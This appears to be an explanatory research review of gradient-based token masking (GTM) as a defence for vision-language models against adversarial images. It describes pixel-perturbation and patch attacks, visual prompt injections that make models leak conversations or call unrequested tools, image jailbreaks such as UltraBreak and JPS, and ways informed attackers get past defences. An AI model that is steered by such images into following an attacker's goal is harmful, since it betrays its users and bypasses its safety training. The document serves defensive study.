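# Defending vision-language models by removing their most influential image tokens

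## How a vision-language model reads an image, and how an image can attack it

A vision-language model takes in an image and some text, usually a question about the image, and writes a reply. Most join an image encoder to a language model. The encoder converts the image into a few hundred or more vectors, called visual tokens, and the language model processes them alongside the text. Anyone who controls the image therefore has some control over the tokens. Pixel changes that a person would hardly notice can make the model name the wrong object, carry out an attacker's instruction or write something its developers trained it to refuse.

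In 2025 and 2026, several research groups proposed broadly the same defense. They score each visual token by how much it influences the output, remove or weaken the few with the highest scores, and have the model answer from what remains. Whether this can work depends on how the model turns an image into an answer.

### From pixels to 576 tokens

LLaVA-1.5 is old by now, but it is a common test subject because its weights are public and its design is simple for a vision-language model. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, built it from three parts: CLIP, a vision encoder already trained to match pictures with captions; a projector, which is a small two-layer network; and Vicuna, a language model with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

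Suppose the image is a photograph of a dog on a sofa. The software makes it square, resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels and cuts it into a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 pixels wide. The encoder turns each patch into an embedding, a vector that represents a piece of the input. The encoder can combine information from all the patches when it computes each embedding, so the embedding for the dog's ear also contains some information about the sofa, and changing a pixel in one corner can alter embeddings elsewhere.

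The projector then converts each embedding to the length that the language model uses for words, producing the 576 visual tokens. The number of tokens varies by model. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that InternVL3.5 merges each block of four tokens into one, leaving 256 for a single view. A model that splits a large picture into several views can produce thousands.

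The model processes the question more simply, by looking up an embedding for each word or word fragment. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) writes the full input as X = [E_A ; E_T], the visual tokens followed by the text embeddings. The language model then applies the same operations to both.

The visual token for a patch of dog is not the embedding of the word "dog", though, and decoding it into vocabulary when it enters the language model yields nothing meaningful. Visual tokens come to resemble words in later layers. Neo and colleagues decoded the tokens layer by layer in LLaVA-1.5 and found that about 24% of the positions covering an object matched the object's name at the best layer, which on average was around the 26th of 33.

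Three more terms come up constantly. The language model is a stack of layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, a vector that starts out as the token's embedding and to which each layer adds something. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. Each token assigns weights to the tokens before it and takes in a weighted sum of their contents:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

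Here Q and K are the vectors whose products set the weights, V holds the contents, d is the length of the K vectors, and M blocks every token from attending to later ones. Because the image comes first in LLaVA-1.5, the words of the question can attend to the visual tokens, but not the reverse. The last token's final hidden state determines the probabilities for the next word of the reply.

A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which a chosen output number, such as the probability of the word "dog", would change if that input changed slightly. Developers use gradients to train models, attackers use them to find which pixels to alter, and some defenders use them to find which tokens to distrust.

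### What an attacker can change

In a perturbation-based attack, the attacker alters the pixel values of an ordinary image so that the model misbehaves. An attacker with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient of their objective with respect to the pixels, move each pixel slightly in the direction that advances the objective, and repeat. *SmoothShift* (Chen, Ouyang and Wu, 2026) ran 100 such updates per round, with up to five rounds per image, and counted the model's worst score.

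The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits how far any pixel value may move. If δ is the change to the image, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, meaning that the largest single entry of δ may not exceed ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each value shift by at most four steps, which is very hard to see. Some papers leave out the denominator and write ε = 16 or ε = 32. A patch attack swaps this limit for a different one: the attacker may repaint pixels freely, but only inside a bounded region. (The attacker's patch has nothing to do with the encoder's 14-pixel patches, and may cover dozens of them.)

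Structure-based attacks put their message in visible content, such as a harmful instruction written in the picture, so they need none of this arithmetic. They work because the model reads the writing correctly.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see replies. They often optimise an image on an open model, hoping it will also work on a closed one. An informed attacker also knows the defence and optimises the image against it.

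### Three aims, and how to count success

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) sorts attacks by the attacker's goal. The survey has three families of attack, not counting tampering with training data.

Some attacks aim only to make the model answer wrongly. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives the example of an altered photograph of a panda that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all described as a dog.

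In visual prompt injection, an image makes the model pursue the attacker's goal instead of the user's. The model might print a fixed string, leak the conversation or, in a system with tools, call a tool that the user didn't ask for. A jailbreak makes the model produce content that it was trained to refuse. In *Localize and Neutralize*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat jailbreaks as an extreme special case of prompt injection and argue, with some justification, that defenders have concentrated on that special case.

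Researchers usually measure an attack with a definite goal by its attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output. If the goal is a fixed string, they can check for an exact match. For looser goals, they ask another language model to judge or set a threshold on a similarity score. The choice can greatly affect the reported rate. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports an average success rate of 66.7% on five closed models, among them Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), with a strict threshold of 0.9, reports between 3% and 15% for its own attack on slightly earlier closed models. The attacks and models also differ, so the threshold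 may not explain the whole gap, but comparing such percentages across papers requires checking what each paper counted as a success.

Clean performance, the model's score on unattacked images, also depends on the test set-up. On TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about writing in photographs, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 58.2 when Liu and colleagues measured it and 48.6 when Chen and colleagues did. The relevant figure is therefore the drop within one set of measurements.

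When the attacker merely wants wrong answers, researchers report the accuracy that survives the attack. These are the TextVQA accuracies that Chen and colleagues measured in late 2026 for models with no defence:

| Model | Clean | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.6 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 76.5 | 26.7 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.1 | 10.7 | 4.4 |

The newer models read text far better than LLaVA-1.5 but are not reliably more robust to attack. Qwen3.5-4B loses nearly all of its performance. These results come from white-box attacks, which are close to the worst case. An attacker without the model's weights would do less damage.

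### The defence and its central difficulty

The defence scores every visual token with some measure of saliency, meaning influence on the model's output, and removes the few tokens with the highest scores. The model then answers from the remaining tokens and the question.

Saliency can be measured from gradients, attention weights or distances between vectors, and these measures can disagree. Tokens can be removed by masking, which replaces a token's vector with zeros or an average and keeps its place in the sequence, or by pruning, which deletes the token. Gradient Token Masking (GTM), the method of Zhang and colleagues, zeroes the tokens with the largest gradient scores. Engineers already prune visual tokens for speed, sometimes keeping only 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576, as in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026). They try to keep the informative tokens, whereas this defence removes the influential ones.

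Removing the most influential image tokens could remove the ones the model needs to answer correctly. If the question is "What animal is on the sofa?", the tokens that most influence a correct answer are presumably the ones covering the dog.

An experiment by Neo and colleagues shows that the problem is real even without an attacker. They took 4,318 photographs, each with a small object covering about 2 to 4% of the picture, and replaced selected visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5 with an average token. They then counted how often the model stopped identifying an object it had identified before. When they replaced the tokens over the object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 on average, the object disappeared from 72% of the model's descriptions. When they replaced 40 tokens at random, it disappeared from only 2%. Most tokens are therefore dispensable for a given question, which is encouraging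 for the defence, but the defence could do harm by removing the few that are nearly indispensable.

In the same experiment, Neo and colleagues also used integrated gradients to rank tokens by how much they contributed to the answer "Yes" when the model was asked whether the object was present. When they replaced the top 40 tokens, about 7% of the image, the object disappeared from 49% of descriptions. On a separate set of 100 images with specific questions such as "What is on the bed?", the model lost half of its correct answers.

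This probably overstates the harm to an ordinary user. The main set of photographs contained only objects that the model could not identify from context once noise covered them, and that were small enough for 40 tokens to cover. The gradient score also targeted one named object, while GTM uses a different score that can be computed without knowing what the question is about. Still, saliency alone does not distinguish a token that matters because an attacker tampered with it from one that matters because it shows the dog. The defence needs tampered tokens to outrank untampered ones when there is an attack, and it needs the remaining tokens to hold enough evidence for an answer when there is none. If the tampering falls on the dog, removing those tokens may stop the attack but also keep the model from answering correctly.

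### Other ways to defend the same model

*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) divides defences into those that change the model during training, those that adapt it during use, and those that leave its parameters unchanged. Token removal belongs to the last group. Its main alternatives are adversarial training, image purification, random image transformations and checks on the output.

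Adversarial training shows the model attacked images during training. This can make the model more resistant to attack, but it takes more computing and often lowers performance on clean images. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 an adversarially fine-tuned vision encoder. TextVQA accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255 rose from 6.2 to 15.5, while clean accuracy fell from 42.9 to 31.0. An encoder adversarially trained on web-scale image-text pairs did much better, with 32.1 under attack and 42.3 clean, but using it requires training a new vision-language model around it.

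Purification is meant to clean the image before the model receives it. DiffPure, which does this with a diffusion model (a type of image generator), stopped every attack in one set of prompt-injection tests by Zhang and colleagues. However, it also raised the time per answer from 3.3 to 7.2 seconds and badly distorted pictures containing text. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that its attack still succeeded 54% of the time against OpenFlamingo, an older open model, after the image was treated with DiffPure.

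Random transformations need less computation and, in recent tests, worked surprisingly well. Chen and colleagues found that shifting an attacked image sideways by three pixels undoes much of the damage, while shifting it by 14 pixels, exactly one encoder patch, helps far less. The attack evidently depends on how its pixels line up with the patch grid. Their defence combines such shifts, rotations or rescalings with light blurring. It raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy under attack from 4.4 to 56.2 but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 4.2 points. An attacker who optimises against the whole range of random transformations reverses part of this gain. Malik and colleagues likewise found that random noise helped against attackers who expected noise but not against fully informed white-box attackers.

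Output checks inspect the model's reply, so they struggle when the reply looks harmless. ECSO, a check designed for unsafe content, left between 57% and 76% of prompt injections working on average across the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested. *VALD* (2026) instead compares the model's replies to several altered copies of the image. This catches an attack that fails on some of the copies, but it can also accept a mistake that the model makes on all of them.

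Token removal acts after purification and before an output check, on the vectors between the encoder and the language model or inside the language model's layers. It needs no retraining, and GTM also needs no second model. Unlike the other four defenses, it assumes that an attack spread over the whole image takes effect through a small share of the tokens.

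## Does an attack depend on only a few image tokens?

Token removal assumes that an attack affects the output through only a few visual tokens, even when the attacker has changed every pixel of the image.

The design of these models makes it plausible that an attack depends on only a few image tokens, but only experiments can show whether real attacks do. The encoder mixes information between patches, so faint changes across the whole picture can add up in a single token. The language model then gives the tokens very unequal weight. An attacker who follows the gradient will tend to make the largest changes to the tokens that move the output most for a given change in the pixels.

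### Three versions of the premise

"The attack depends on a few tokens" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is easy to mistake for evidence for another. Take an attacked image with visual tokens e₁ to eₙ, and let S be a small set of them, perhaps 5%. The premise could then be any of these claims:

- Removing S stops the attack. If the defender zeroes the tokens in S and leaves the other 95% as they are, the attacker no longer gets the intended output.
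- S is enough for the attack. If someone keeps S and blanks the other 95%, the attacker still gets the intended output.
- Every attack has such an S. No image within the perturbation budget can fool the model without relying on a small set of tokens whose removal would stop it.

An attack might need 300 tokens together. Removing any 30 of them would stop it, even though those 30 would have no effect on their own. Or an attacker might plant the same effect in two separate groups of 30 tokens. Either group would be enough for the attack to work, so removing only one would not stop it.

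A defence can stop the attacks it encounters if removing a few influential tokens makes them fail, even if those tokens aren't enough to cause the attack by themselves. Whether they are enough matters more for explaining the attack and for engineers who prune tokens for speed. If a few influential tokens are enough for an attack to succeed, a pruning method that keeps them will keep the attack too. The defence would protect against an informed attacker only if every attack depended on a few tokens, because such an attacker could search for exceptions.

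### Zeroing one stretch of tokens at a time

In the paper that introduced GTM, Zhang and colleagues tested whether removal works. They took the sequence of token vectors from an attacked image and replaced w consecutive vectors, starting at position j, with zeros:

ẽᵢ = 0 if j ≤ i ≤ j + w − 1, and ẽᵢ = eᵢ otherwise.

They gave the altered sequence to the language model and recorded the attack success rate. They repeated this measurement at each starting position of the window, using different window widths.

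At most positions the attack worked about as well as before, but its success rate dropped sharply in one or more narrow stretches.

Zhang and colleagues show this pattern in three settings, all on the open model Qwen2-VL. In the first, they used ImgHijack, a method for making a single image that hijacks the model across many user prompts. The image made the model print a fixed string, and each pixel could change by up to 32 steps. In the second, the attacker had the same aim but could repaint only a patch with a size of 100 pixels. The third used a jailbreak image with changes of up to 64 steps.

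Zero vectors are unusual inputs, so any gap in the sequence might confuse the model enough to spoil an attack. The experiment controls for this because all windows of a given width contain the same number of zeros. Most of them don't weaken the attack, so the effect depends on which tokens the window covers.

The patch setting is less informative than the two whole-image settings, where the attacker could have used any part of the picture. A patch attack changes pixels in only one part, so it isn't very surprising that only some of the tokens matter, although the encoder could have spread the effect further.

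A plateau is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows only that the model can lose those tokens while it still has all the others. If an attack had a backup copy elsewhere in the image, the window would cover one copy at a time, and removing either would have no effect. Consecutive tokens are also a rather arbitrary group to remove. Image tokens normally run row by row, so a short window covers a horizontal strip and misses the tokens directly above and below it. If an attack relied on tokens scattered over the image, the window would remove only a few of them at once.

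Results from three images on one model may not generalise far. The budgets of 32 and 64 steps are also much larger than the 2 and 4 steps that were enough to ruin the text-reading accuracy of newer models. A fainter perturbation might concentrate in the same way, but these three settings don't test that.

Zhang and colleagues write that the image contains a sparse substructure "capable of maintaining full performance", meaning that the few tokens are enough. Their test does not establish this, because they would have to keep the tokens in the valleys and blank everything else, and they report no such experiment.

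### Which tokens the attack distorts

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models under Visual Token Compression* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an attack had moved each token from its clean value, instead of removing tokens and observing the output.

They used VEAttack, an attack that pushes the encoder's embeddings away from their clean directions. It has no target answer and ignores the user's question; its only aim is to make the model wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues applied it to 100 images on LLaVA and computed a feature gap for each token:

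dᵢ = 1 − cos(zᵢ, zᵢ′)

Here zᵢ is the token's vector for the clean image and zᵢ′ its vector for the attacked one. The gap is zero when the vectors point in the same direction and grows with the angle between them. The team ranked the tokens by the attention they received on the attacked image, then averaged the gap over the top K tokens for increasing values of K. The average was highest for the smallest K and fell steadily as K grew, so the tokens with the most attention were, on average, the most distorted.

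This agrees with the sliding-window result even though the model, the kind of attack and the measurement were all different, which makes the agreement more meaningful. The finding is milder, though, because a falling average means only that the lower-ranked tokens are less distorted than the ones above them, and they may still be quite distorted. The team also describes the decline as gradual, whereas the sliding-window plots have abrupt valleys.

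The ranking comes from the attacked image, so on its own it doesn't show whether the attack distorted tokens that were already important or changed which tokens get attention. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is More — Until It Breaks*, found that attention rankings change very easily. They added random noise of up to 16 or 32 steps per pixel and had the model keep only its top-ranked tokens, which lowered its accuracy. When they kept the noisy image but used the ranking from the clean one, accuracy returned almost to its clean level, so the noise had changed the tokens' ranking but done little damage to their content.

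A defender has only the image that arrives, so the choice of which tokens to remove must rely on the ranking from the attacked image. The feature-gap result is encouraging because, at least for VEAttack, the most affected tokens rank near the top on that image. It does not show that the same tokens would have ranked near the top before the attack.

Distortion also seems to do more harm when it falls on tokens with high attention. Zhang, Liu and colleagues built an attack, CAGE, and compared two ways of choosing which tokens it should concentrate on. Without an attack, LLaVA's accuracy on the question-answering benchmark VQA-v2 was 74.5%. With a budget of 2 steps, CAGE lowered it to 49.4% when guided by attention and to 65.2% when guided by the size of the tokens' internal vectors.

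### Are the few tokens enough by themselves?

The same paper comes close to a keep-only test because it is mainly about token compression, which prunes or merges visual tokens to make the model faster. The most severe setting leaves LLaVA with 16 of its 576 tokens, fewer than 3%.

On TextVQA, VEAttack cut accuracy from 57.5% to 34.7% when the model had all its image tokens, and from 40.1% to 25.5% when it had only 16, averaged over five compression methods. These are relative drops of 40% and 36%, so discarding nearly all the tokens gave hardly any protection. This is presumably because most of these methods tend to keep the high-attention tokens, which the attack distorts most.

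So a few tokens can be enough to make a model answer wrongly. But a wrong answer is the easiest of the attacker's aims to achieve, and a model reduced to 16 tokens already performs poorly. Making it print an exact string or call a particular tool is much harder, and this experiment doesn't cover either. Some of the compression methods also merge discarded tokens into the ones they keep, so the remaining 16 can contain traces of the rest.

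Other results in the paper, however, suggest that an attack does more damage when it distorts more tokens. When the attack distorted only the 16 tokens with the most attention and the model then used 192, accuracy was 60.4%, compared with 50.7% when the attack distorted the top 192. The less-distorted tokens evidently helped the model recover. With all 576 tokens in use, accuracy was 54.2% when CAGE concentrated on the top 64 tokens at most, and 49.0% when it reached as far as the top 384.

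These results only partly favour the defence. A model can fall back on its cleaner tokens, which token removal requires. But the most damaging attack on the full model was not the most concentrated one. An attacker who wants wrong answers does better by spreading the distortion over hundreds of tokens, and removing a few dozen will leave much of it in place.

*Sparse Tokens Suffice* (2026) provides some evidence from audio models that an attack depends on only a few tokens. It reports that a small subset of tokens carried most of the gradient during jailbreak attacks on 100 samples.

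### Attention spreads out under attack

Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that attention in the vision encoder was less concentrated for attacked images than for clean ones. One might expect the opposite if an attack works through a few tokens, because those tokens would draw an unusual share of the attention.

They turned this into a detector. CLIP keeps a summary token for the image as a whole, and the detector reads how much attention that token pays to each image token. It rescales these weights so that they add up to 1, then sums the K largest:

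m_K = â₍₁₎ + â₍₂₎ + … + â₍K₎

where â₍₁₎ is the largest weight, â₍₂₎ the next largest, and so on. To take invented numbers, the top four tokens might hold 40% of the attention on a clean photograph and 25% after an attack. If the sum falls below a threshold, the detector flags the image.

The team chose the threshold using 40% of its examples and tested it on the rest. In a harder test, it chose the threshold using VEAttack images and applied it to a different attack.

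| Top tokens counted | Accuracy, same attack | False alarms | Accuracy, different attack | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 5.0% | 0.877 | 13.7% |
| 2 | 0.920 | 8.0% | 0.907 | 8.3% |
| 4 | 0.940 | 3.0% | 0.925 | 8.3% |
| 16 | 0.860 | 19.0% | 0.772 | 3.5% |

Detection worked best with four tokens. Using 16 made attacked and clean images harder to tell apart, and the detector missed 42% of the attacked images when tested on the unfamiliar attack. With four tokens, accuracy barely fell on that attack, but the false-alarm rate nearly tripled.

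An accuracy of 0.94 overstates the detector's usefulness because it corresponds to a test in which half the images are attacked. If one image in a thousand were attacked in ordinary use, then out of 100,000 images the detector would catch 91 of the 100 attacks and raise about 3,000 false alarms, or 33 for every attack it caught. With the threshold from the wrong attack, it would raise closer to 90 false alarms for every attack caught.

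An attack can spread attention more evenly across tokens and still distort the most-attended tokens the most. The feature gap measures how far a token's features have moved, while the detector measures the share of total attention that the top tokens hold. After the attack, the top tokens hold a smaller share than the top tokens of a clean image would.

That rules out the simple picture in which the attacker makes a few tokens stand out and the defender looks for them. Abnormally high encoder attention is the wrong sign to look for, at least with these attacks. GTM instead ranks tokens by gradient, and it mainly targets attacks that force a particular output, which might affect attention differently.

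### Must every attack have a small core?

None of these experiments could establish that it must. They sample a few existing attacks, whose designers were not trying to avoid concentration.

*Break the Visual Perception* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack designed to disturb all the visual tokens and the relations among them. This design doesn't show that the distortion is spread evenly, since VEAttack's objective also covers every token and its distortion was still uneven.

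*Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer exception. Its attack keeps the features of the most-attended tokens close to their clean values and causes errors mainly after token compression. Because it targets compressed models, it provides little evidence about how GTM would perform, but it shows that distortion need not be concentrated in the tokens where VEAttack puts it. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, attackers who knew about GTM got past it more often than those who didn't.

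### Writing and pictures

The premise that an attack depends on only a few image tokens fits structure-based attacks least well. Suppose an attacker writes a harmful instruction in three lines across an image for LLaVA-1.5, in letters 28 pixels tall. Each line crosses all 24 columns of the patch grid and at least two of its rows, so the writing covers at least 144 of the 576 tokens. A defender who removed 5% of the image's tokens would remove 29. Even if all 29 contained writing, about 80% of the writing would remain, and a sentence with a few letters missing is often still readable.

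Zhang and colleagues present GTM as a defence against perturbation-based attacks. They argue that removing the few most influential tokens should usually leave objects in ordinary images recognisable, because the meaning of even a small object can be spread over several tokens and their context. The argument is reasonable, but it applies equally to a written instruction or a picture of a weapon, so if it holds, GTM should usually leave harmful content recognisable too.

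Experiments with much larger removals suggest the same. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs*, used MM-SafetyBench, a collection of harmful requests that rely on generated pictures and written words. They removed the entire foreground of each image, where one would expect the harmful content to be. The attack success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 59.4% to 50.0%.

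Some of the remaining attacks may succeed because background tokens can hold some information about the foreground. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) likewise reports heatmaps in which dangerous meaning comes from both an object and its surroundings. Some attacks may not depend on the image at all, since over a third still worked after Wang, Lyu and colleagues deleted 99% of the image tokens at random. A defence that acts only on image tokens cannot stop an attack that works through the accompanying text alone.

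The main evidence that an attack depends on only a few tokens comes from *SafePTR* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which classed between 0.56% and 1.66% of tokens as harmful in attacks of this kind. However, that count depends on a distance threshold, and the paper's defence removes 10% of tokens.

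## Ranking tokens by gradient and zeroing the top few

A defender can't run the sliding-window test on a live system, because they don't know whether an incoming image contains an attack or what the attacker wants. GTM replaces the repeated trials with a single gradient calculation that scores every visual token before the model generates any text.

*GradMask* (Moon, Joty and Chi, 2022) had already used gradients to choose which words to mask when checking whether someone had tampered with a passage. This took at most one forward and one backward pass through the model. GTM does a similar calculation on image tokens but doesn't try to detect attacks. It masks the top few tokens of every image, clean or not, and the model answers from the rest.

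### The algorithm

Take the photograph of the dog on the sofa again, with LLaVA-1.5 and the question "What animal is on the sofa?" GTM works as follows:

1. The encoder and projector turn the image into 576 visual tokens, e₁ to e₅₇₆, as they always do.
2. The language model processes these tokens and the question as far as its last hidden layer. At the position where it is about to choose the first word of the reply, this produces a hidden state h₁, a vector of 4,096 numbers.
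3. The software computes the length of h₁ and works backwards through the network to find the gradient of that length with respect to each visual token.
4. Each token's gradient is itself a vector, and the length of that vector is the token's score.
5. The software sets the k tokens with the highest scores to zero, leaves the others alone and has the model answer from the altered sequence.

In symbols, the score of token j is

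s_j = ‖ ∇_{e_j} ‖h₁‖₂ ‖₂

The inner bars give the length of the hidden state, and the outer bars give the length of the gradient. A score of 2 means that if e_j moves a tiny distance in the direction that most affects the length of h₁, that length changes by twice the distance. One backward pass computes the gradients for all 576 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues set k to 5% of the tokens, which is about 29 tokens for LLaVA-1.5 and about 13 for a model with 256 tokens. They chose 5% because masking more did little to reduce attack success further and began to lower the model's scores on ordinary tasks.

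Computing the score doesn't require guessing the attacker's goal. The score does depend on the user's question, because the language model computes h₁ from the image and the question together. The same photograph can therefore lose different tokens for different questions.

### Scores based on the words of the answer

The length of a hidden state is an odd thing to measure. A more natural choice would be to ask which tokens most affect the answer. If the answer consists of the words t₁ to t_l, the prompt is x and the image is y, that score is

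‖ ∇_{e_j} log P(t₁, …, t_l | x, y) ‖₂

Zhang and colleagues treat this full-answer gradient as the ideal but reject it as too slow. The defender would have to generate the whole answer, backpropagate through all of it, mask the tokens and then generate a second answer. In their tests, an undefended answer took 3.28 seconds on average, so generating two would take about 6.6 seconds, not counting the gradient computation. Some operators might accept that, given that DiffPure takes 7.2 seconds. The published tables don't include this version, so readers can't tell how much protection is lost by using the faster scores.

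The obvious shortcut is to use only the first word:

‖ ∇_{e_j} π(t₁ | x, y) ‖₂

where π is the probability that the model gives to that word. This needs no finished answer, and it is a sensible score when the attack changes how the reply begins. It breaks down when the attacker's target and the honest answer start with the same word. Suppose someone makes a harmful request. The model would normally begin its refusal with "I'm sorry", and the attacker wants a reply that begins "I can help". In both cases the first word is "I", and the model may be almost certain of it.

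The gradient of the log-probability of "I" shrinks as the model becomes nearly certain of that word. With a two-word vocabulary, the log-probability rises at a rate of 1 − p per unit increase in the raw score of "I" relative to the other word's, where p is the current probability of "I". That rate is 0.4 when p is 0.6 and 0.001 when p is 0.999. The problem for the ranking is that the order of the tokens now depends on what makes "I" more likely than other opening words, whereas the attack changes the response from the second word on. Shrinking every token's gradient by the same factor would not matter, since the ranking uses only their order.

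Zhang and colleagues prove that if the model is nearly certain of the shared first word and the attack has moved the embeddings only slightly, the first-word gradient is nearly the same on the attacked image as on the clean one. A defender who ranks tokens by this gradient would therefore mask the tokens that matter for an ordinary reading of the image.

They use h₁ because it holds far more information than the choice of one word. Two hidden states can both lead to "I" and still differ in thousands of other ways, so an attack on the rest of the reply may leave traces in h₁.

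### How much the hidden state helps

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used each score to choose the tokens and masked them in the same way. When the attack changed the first word, 0.91% of attacks succeeded with either score. When the first words matched, 30.91% of attacks succeeded with the first-word score and 24.55% with the hidden-state score.

With the hidden state, successful attacks fall from 34 to 27 out of 110, so about a quarter still get through. This is thin evidence that the hidden state helps, because chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven in samples of that size.

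A larger test with two recent jailbreak methods gives better evidence. UltraBreak, from *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), optimises a single image to work across many harmful requests and to carry over to models other than the one it was built on. The method in *JPS* (2025) divides the work: a perturbed image gets past the model's safety training, while several cooperating AI agents refine a text prompt that steers the reply towards useful harmful content. Zhang and colleagues chose these attacks because methods of this kind control how the reply begins. They ran both on Qwen2-VL-7B with all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard collection, and measured these attack success rates:

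| Attack | No defence | First-word score | Hidden-state score (GTM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraBreak | 71.54% | 13.08% | 7.88% |
| JPS | 97.69% | 31.54% | 20.19% |

The two scores differ by 27 requests for UltraBreak and 59 for JPS, which is hard to attribute to chance. But most of the protection comes from masking by either gradient. Against JPS, the first-word score removes 66 percentage points, and switching to the hidden state removes another 11.

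Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to matching first words, but this explanation is less certain than the improvement itself, because they don't report how often these replies began with the word the model would have chosen anyway. The remaining risk varies with the test set. In a smaller experiment, they found that GTM let through 10% of JPS attacks, half the rate in the table.

### The theorem behind the score

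Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for the hidden-state score. Let L = −log P(t₁, …, t_l | x, y) be the attacker's loss, which is low when the model is likely to write the attacker's target. Their theorem covers attacks that succeed with a matching first word. For these,

‖ ∇_{e_j} L ‖₂ = C · s_j + O(ε)

with the same positive constant C for every token. Here ε is the size of the change to the embeddings, not the pixel budget, and O(ε) is an error that shrinks along with it. If the equation holds, the cheap score puts the tokens in the same order as the expensive full-answer gradient, except where two scores are very close.

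The proof separates the loss on the first word from the loss on the rest of the answer. The first word's contribution is roughly the same as on a clean image, so the proof treats it as background. It then assumes that the image affects the later words mainly through h₁. By the chain rule, token j's contribution to the gradient is J_jᵀg, where J_j is the matrix that describes how h₁ responds to small changes in e_j, and g is the direction in which a change to h₁ most affects the loss on the rest of the answer.

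The same rule applied to the score gives

s_j = ‖ J_jᵀh₁ ‖₂ / ‖ h₁ ‖₂

The two expressions are identical except that one contains g where the other contains h₁. The proof assumes that g ≈ λh₁ for some positive number λ, meaning the direction driving the rest of the answer is parallel to the hidden state. The theorem follows from this assumption in a line or two, but the order can reverse if the assumption doesn't hold.

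A model small enough to work out by hand shows how. Suppose there are two image tokens, each made of two numbers, and

h₁ = W₁e₁ + W₂e₂

Let W₁ be the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and let W₂ = diag(0.1, 2), which multiplies the first number by 0.1 and the second by 2. With e₁ = (2.8, 2) and e₂ = (2, 1), the hidden state is (3, 4), which has length 5.

The gradient of that length with respect to e₁ is W₁ᵀ(3, 4)/5 = (0.6, 0.8), so the first token scores 1.0. For e₂ it is W₂ᵀ(3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 1.6), so the second token scores 1.6. If GTM can mask only one token, it masks the second.

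Now suppose the rest of the attacker's answer depends only on the first number in h₁, so that g = (1, 0). The true gradients then have lengths 1.0 for the first token and 0.1 for the second, which reverses their order. Masking the second token, as GTM would, lowers the first number in h₁ from 3 to 2.8 and leaves the attack almost intact. Masking the first token would lower it to 0.2.

Real models need not behave like the one in this example. The example shows only that the theorem's conclusion depends on the assumption about g, and Zhang and colleagues report no measurement of whether that assumption holds. Their experiments compare attack success rates, not the rankings.

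Sending the later words through h₁ is also a problem. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model writes one word at a time, computing each one from the image, the prompt and the words already written. In the usual design, the last layer's hidden state at a given position serves only to choose the next word. Later words attend to what the earlier layers computed, including for the image tokens, so h₁ has no further effect on the reply once the model has chosen its first word. It may still carry signs of the attack, because the attacked tokens shaped it too, but the attack does not work through it.

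### Before or after the final normalisation

Most current language models rescale the last hidden state before using it to choose a word. LLaMA, from which LLaVA-1.5's language model descends, uses RMSNorm, which *Annotated LLama* gives as

RMSNorm(x) = γ · x / √( (1/H) Σ xᵢ² )

Here H is the number of entries in the vector, and γ is a list of learned gains, one for each entry. The formula divides the vector by the typical size of its entries. GTM's score is based on the length of h₁, so it matters a great deal whether h₁ is the vector before or after this step.

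Suppose h₁ is the vector before normalisation. Doubling h₁ then doubles the top and bottom of the fraction, so the normalised vector stays the same. Anything the model computes from the normalised vector is therefore independent of the length of h₁, and a small step along h₁ has no effect on the output. This means the direction g must be perpendicular to h₁, but the theorem assumes that it is parallel.

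Taking the vector after normalisation removes that contradiction, but if all the gains were 1, the normalised vector would have length √H (64 for a vector of 4,096 numbers) whatever the image contained, so every token would score zero. Real gains are unequal, so the length varies a little, but the score then measures how far a token shifts magnitude between entries with large gains and entries with small ones. It is hard to see why that should track an attacker's influence.

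Zhang and colleagues define h₁ as the representation "at the last hidden layer" but don't specify whether they mean before or after normalisation. The two are easy to confuse in code. Hugging Face's *Model outputs*, the documentation for a widely used software library, says that the last entry in a model's list of hidden states doesn't always match the output named "last hidden state", because some models normalise the vector before returning it. Two engineers implementing GTM from the published formula could therefore mask different tokens.

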